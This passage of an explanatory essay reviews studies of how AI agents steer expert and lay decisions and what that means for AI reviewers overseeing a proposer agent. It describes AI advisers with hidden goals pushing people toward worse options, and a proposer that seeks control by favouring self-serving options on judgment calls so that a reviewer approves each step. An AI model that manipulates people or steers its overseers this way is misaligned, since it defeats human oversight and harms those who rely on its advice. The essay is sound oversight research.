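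The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time across the four choices. If the decisions were independent, they would choose the agent's option on all four about 55% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Yet 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

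Most studies of over-reliance count how often people accept wrong advice, but in this trial neither option was wrong. Because a coin toss set the agent's preference, analysts who weren't influenced by the agent would have matched it half the time. Instead, the analysts matched it in 86% of choices and went against it in 14%. Assuming that nobody picked an option because the agent opposed it, the difference means that the agent's preference decided about 72% of the choices.

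The trial does not show whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they deferred to it. The agent argued for only one option and seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The access-control plan also depends on choices with no single right answer, such as how long a server must be idle before the company treats it as retired. A proposer seeking more control could favour the option that helped it each time, and a reviewer who looks only for mistakes would approve every step.

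### What 50 analysts can and cannot show

The researchers specified four effects to measure, although they registered this plan only after the first 17 analysts had started:

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's preference | Probability of an effect this large by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which option the analyst chose, over the four choices | 72 percentage points | Below 0.1% |
| Abandoning a position the analyst had already taken | 53 points | Below 0.1% |
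| The final recommendation | 17 points | 6.9% |
| Making a recommendation at odds with the analyst's own estimate | 23 points | 11% |

The first two effects are so large that fifty people are enough to establish them. The last two may be real, but the sample is too small to tell. The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier choices. In an unplanned analysis, the options the agent favoured on those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

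The sample is also too small to show whether expertise modestly reduces the agent's influence. Research experience, education and self-rated skill did not reliably reduce it. But even if each analyst's four choices were independent, comparing the 25 most experienced analysts with the 25 least experienced would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

All the analysts worked on the same task with artificial data, and they knew the statistical methods but not farming. An agent told to take sides may also be more one-sided than usual. Still, ordinary agents have preferences too. KIberblick reports that an agent without assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so teams that all consulted it might agree for that reason alone.

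Influence of this kind can also lead people to worse choices. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave 233 people AI advice on decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had one best option, and some AI advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse one. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 97.5% of people with a neutral adviser called it helpful, compared with 87% of those whose adviser had only a hidden goal and 79% of those whose adviser also used established influence tactics. The decisions were hypothetical, so people may have had less reason to examine the advice than they would with their own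 money.

### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Earlier research seemed to show that people could supervise a stronger model by talking to it. In a 2022 experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who discussed hard questions with a language model answered more accurately than either unaided people or the model alone. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

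Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and found little sign of this. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. The researchers suggest a simpler explanation, that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. The evidence is indirect, since harder questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. Still, this strategy alone can make a pairing of person and model look impressive.

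Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions. A person knows the answers to 40 and guesses the rest, so she gets about 70 right. A model gets 60 right, and its 40 errors are spread evenly, so 16 of them are on questions she knows. If she corrects those 16 and accepts everything else, the pair gets 76 right, more than either gets alone.

Now suppose a better model gets 90 right, and only one of its ten errors is on a question she knows. The pair gets 91 right, which looks better, but she now catches 10% of the model's errors instead of 40%. As the model improves, it makes fewer of the mistakes she can recognise. AI judges show a similar decline with stronger solvers.

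Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions after talking to GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always copying its answer.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They first estimated the answer, then saw GPT-4's answer and a warning that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

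GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. People given the checking questions were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. Neither the research nor the guidance helped people do better than if they had always accepted GPT-4's answer. Experts judged that only 39% of the checking questions GPT-4 wrote for its wrong answers were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth.

After their research, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the model. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but some increase is reasonable. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and people would find a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Finding none should raise their confidence in an answer from 75% to about 78%. The mistake is to treat a failed search as strong evidence when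 the searcher would probably have missed a flaw anyway.

The participants' confidence rose less when the model was wrong, so their research helped somewhat. They were laypeople checking a model from 2023, and experts might have caught more of its errors.

### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both the people and the AI when the people were better at the task, and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Working together tended to make decisions less accurate but improve the quality of created content.

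That review describes an earlier generation of AI, and even there the overall loss disappeared among studies from 2022 and 2023. More recent experiments, with agents that do much of the work themselves, have mixed results. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 6% of the analyses done with AI in the Anthropic trial had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. But the comparison group was only 11 people, who had chosen to work without AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

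In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals with varying experience used the same AI agent for a data-science test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and finished less as a result. This is compatible with the Anthropic trial, where expertise gave no reliable protection, because experts can recognise invalid solutions and the trial gave them nothing invalid to recognise.

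People can also defer too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which radiologists saw the predictions of an AI tool that was more accurate than two-thirds of them. Access to the tool did not improve their accuracy on average, partly because they often overrode its confident predictions. These doctors needed a better way to tell which predictions to reject, and making them more reluctant to defer would not have helped.

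### Remedies tested on people

People are often told to form their own judgment before they see the advice. In 77% of decisions in the Anthropic trial, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. When the analyst had already taken one and the agent disagreed, the analyst still switched 60% of the time. Forming a view first may offer some protection, but the researchers did not assign anyone to do so, and the analysts who took a position early may have been unusually sure of themselves.

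A first judgment is also of little use if it is a guess. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment all recorded an estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer. They assigned the right answer an average probability of only about 54%, so they had little reason to stick to their estimates.

Requiring reasons does not guarantee independent thought either, since most of Anthropic's analysts gave the agent's reasons as their own. But they wrote these justifications after the task, so the trial does not show whether they would have chosen differently had they expected to defend each choice. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) recommends instructing the agent to point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide otherwise. He also wants analysts to be able to say how their conclusions would change under the alternatives. An analyst who reran the farming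 estimate with the other measure of productivity would at least learn whether the recommendation depended on the choice of measure.

In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, half of the participants also read an argument for each answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other half and 75% for the model itself.

Warning people about an AI's bias seems to do little to reduce its influence. Researchers at Cornell Tech had people write short essays with an AI tool whose suggestions favoured one side of an issue. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that participants' opinions moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and that the shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

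People may also need to keep doing some of the work themselves so that they can still review it. In a randomised trial by Anthropic, 52 software engineers learned to use unfamiliar programming tools. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports that those who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just done, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The AI users were only slightly faster.

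### How AI reviewers differ from people

People get tired, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that they review less carefully when approval requests are too frequent or too urgent. The data centre's managers can avoid this by giving each plan to a fresh copy of an AI reviewer.

The 50 analysts were also different people, and some resisted the agent. Copies of one AI reviewer share its weaknesses, so a proposer that finds an argument that persuades one copy could use it every time.

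A person who signs off a plan can be held responsible for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that responsibility requires a human who understood what the system was doing and could influence it. An AI reviewer's approval cannot meet that requirement. If the managers rely on three AI approvals without understanding the plan, they remain formally responsible for a decision that no accountable person has assessed.

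Turner notes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The coin toss measures that influence better. AI reviewers are easier to test than people. The managers could take a decision with two defensible options, have the proposer argue for one option to a fresh copy of a reviewer and for the other option to a second fresh copy, and see whether the verdict changes. If it changes in 72 of 100 such decisions, the proposer is making most of those decisions.

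The managers could then retrain the reviewer on plans in which experts have found or planted flaws. If the managers instead used their own past verdicts as the right answers, and had followed the proposer as often as the analysts followed their agent, they would train the reviewer to defer.
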